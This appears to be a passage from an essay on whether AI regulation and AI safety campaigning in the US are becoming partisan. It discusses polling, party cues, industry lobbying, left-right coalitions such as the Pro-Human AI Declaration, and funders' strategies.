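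Some Republicans still pushed for AI regulation. Politico's *Poll* (2026) reports that Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida pushed an AI "bill of rights", which failed, and that the White House told Republicans in Utah it categorically opposed their AI safety bill. Senator Marsha Blackburn has her own large federal proposal, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act (Institute for Family Studies, 2026). Dean Ball, who led the drafting of Trump's AI plan, told Politico that most Republican voters don't accept that having no regulation is best. For now, Republican voters are closer to the campaigners' position than the White House is.

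### How issues become partisan

Research on climate change suggests that party leaders strongly influence whether an issue becomes partisan. In *Party Cues in the News*, Merkley and Stecula (2020) argue that Democratic leaders' statements in support of climate science caused a backlash among Republican voters. According to Big Think, these statements became more common in the news before Republican doubt rose, and changes in opinion did not predict changes in the statements. Their experiment with nearly 3,000 adults, who read about the scientific consensus along with a politician's signal of where his or her party stood, supported the same conclusion.

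Leaders don't have this power over every issue. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, found that following the news was strongly linked to conservatives' doubts about climate change but not to their doubts about evolution. Opinions on AI treaties are probably more like those on climate, since few voters had views on such treaties before politicians started arguing about them. Politicians may find it harder to change a truck driver's fear of losing his job to a machine.

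Republican concern about AI fell between 2023 and 2025, when pause campaigns were tiny. The timing better fits two actions by party leaders, Biden's executive order of October 2023 and Trump's embrace of the AI industry. Experts had helped to shape Biden's order, so if it contributed to the decline, expert policy work may have helped to make AI partisan.

Company reputations also fit this explanation. Axios (2026) reported that OpenAI's reputation score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and that the gap had grown to 12 points by 2026. The gap was only one point for Anthropic, which had angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Axios suggests that Trump's support for AI may have reassured some of his party. Protesters had marched on both companies, so protest doesn't easily explain the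 difference between them.

The industry has also played a part. Jacobson and her colleagues studied state laws passed between 2019 and 2022 in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. Legislators cooperated while AI's place in politics was unsettled and supporters could keep it separate from subjects the parties already fought over. Cooperation became harder once AI was tied to those subjects, lobbying was better coordinated, and stronger proposals replaced mild ones.

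A public campaign could easily make AI more partisan by linking it to inequality or by bringing in groups that one party dislikes. But a quiet attempt to pass a strong law would also provoke lobbyists. Some of the division probably comes from seeking stronger laws, publicly or not.

Election spending is a weaker explanation. Leading the Future's most expensive attack was on a Democrat in a Democratic primary, and its rival, Public First, backed both Democrats and Republicans. An industry that may need 60 votes in the Senate has good reason to keep support in both parties.

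### The left-right coalition

Bernie Sanders is now the best-known politician calling for a ban on superintelligence. If AI becomes partisan the way climate change did, his support could turn Republicans against the idea. He met privately with Yudkowsky and Soares a month before he announced his data center bill, and as far as anyone knows, he wasn't won over by a march. A funder who paid only for private briefings could therefore have helped win his support and run the same risk of making the issue partisan.

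Conservatives have also taken up the issue. The Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* reports that these voters prefer candidates who would regulate AI companies and hold them liable for harm. They also agreed more with statements by Pope Leo XIV and Senator Josh Hawley than with one by the AI investor Marc Andreessen. The institute supports such rules and chose the statements, so the comparison may favor its side.

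It also signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a statement published in March on keeping humans in charge of AI. More than 40 organizations are listed as signatories:

- **Labor:** the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the AFL-CIO's technology institute
- **The left:** Progressive Democrats of America and Public Citizen
- **Religious and conservative groups:** the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Institute for Family Studies
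- **AI safety:** the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and PauseAI.

Conservative groups signed alongside PauseAI even though it demands a pause. But signing a statement commits a group to very little, and the unions and progressive groups have far more members than the conservative ones. A better test would be whether the same organizations lobbied for the same bill.

The similarly named Pro-Human AI Coalition is a separate group of more than 50 organizations, and the Future of Life Institute sits on its steering committee. It coordinates policy work and develops campaign messages, so it might be able to organize that kind of joint lobbying.

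### Whether staying out of campaigns would help

Large funders have already tried staying out of public campaigns. Narrow research makes up much of Coefficient's AI grants, according to Olvera, but the Trump administration attacked AI safety groups anyway.

This is good evidence that avoiding campaigns doesn't keep a funder out of party politics, but much weaker evidence that campaigns do no harm, because paying for marches might have brought worse attacks. Hostility from one administration also doesn't mean Republican voters are hostile, since most of them still thought in late September that AI was developing too fast.

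The field's connections with Democrats may explain some of the hostility. Moskovitz and Tuna gave about $20 million to help Democrats in the 2016 election, and Muehlhauser has acknowledged that most people in AI governance are left of center and know more people on the left. But the left doesn't see AI safety as its own cause either. A former Biden official quoted by Transformer said that Silicon Valley places effective altruists "one step to the right of Elizabeth Warren", while the left in Washington thinks they are "the devil".

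Muehlhauser wrote in late 2024 that reducing the risks of AI through policy was "not an inherently liberal or conservative goal". He said that nearly all the American work his team funded was nonpartisan or bipartisan, and that work with conservatives was especially urgent and neglected. Good Ventures had told his team that it was not the right funder for some right-of-center advocacy, so the team recommended those projects to other donors. He thought there was enough money available (millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions) but too few good proposals.

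One critic replied that Good Ventures' reluctance had greatly reduced the money available and discouraged people from starting groups that work with the right. If so, the caution of the field's largest funder made the field more partisan. Good Ventures became more open to right-of-center policy work in October 2025, which should help show whether a lack of money had been the problem.

### How campaigns try to appeal to both parties

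*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* argues that advocates should keep quiet about other causes, but also that the movement should recruit champions on both the left and the right.

Readers disagreed about whether to court both the left and the right. One wanted to join the left, which already opposed AI, and thought the right cared only about industry and war. Another replied that much of the left thinks AI is a scam that doesn't work, which is a poor basis for a campaign against superintelligence. The essay's defender named Hawley, Blackburn, DeSantis and Marjorie Taylor Greene as Republicans who were seriously worried about AI, and pointed out that their party would hold power until at least 2028.

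Humans in Control puts its questions to candidates of every party, but it is too new to have results. Humans First had a head of its "left coalition" in early 2026 but had become a conservative organization by the end of spring. The change might mean one group can't easily speak to both sides, though Humans First's new leadership could have had other reasons for it.

Separate groups may find it easier to speak to their own side and sign a common demand, as they did with the declaration, but the choice of demand would still matter. According to Labow, keeping AI under human control is about equally important to Democrats and Republicans, whereas a treaty would require working with other countries, which most Republicans oppose at the outset. A campaign for a treaty would probably win more Republican votes by presenting it as a way to stop China from building superintelligence.
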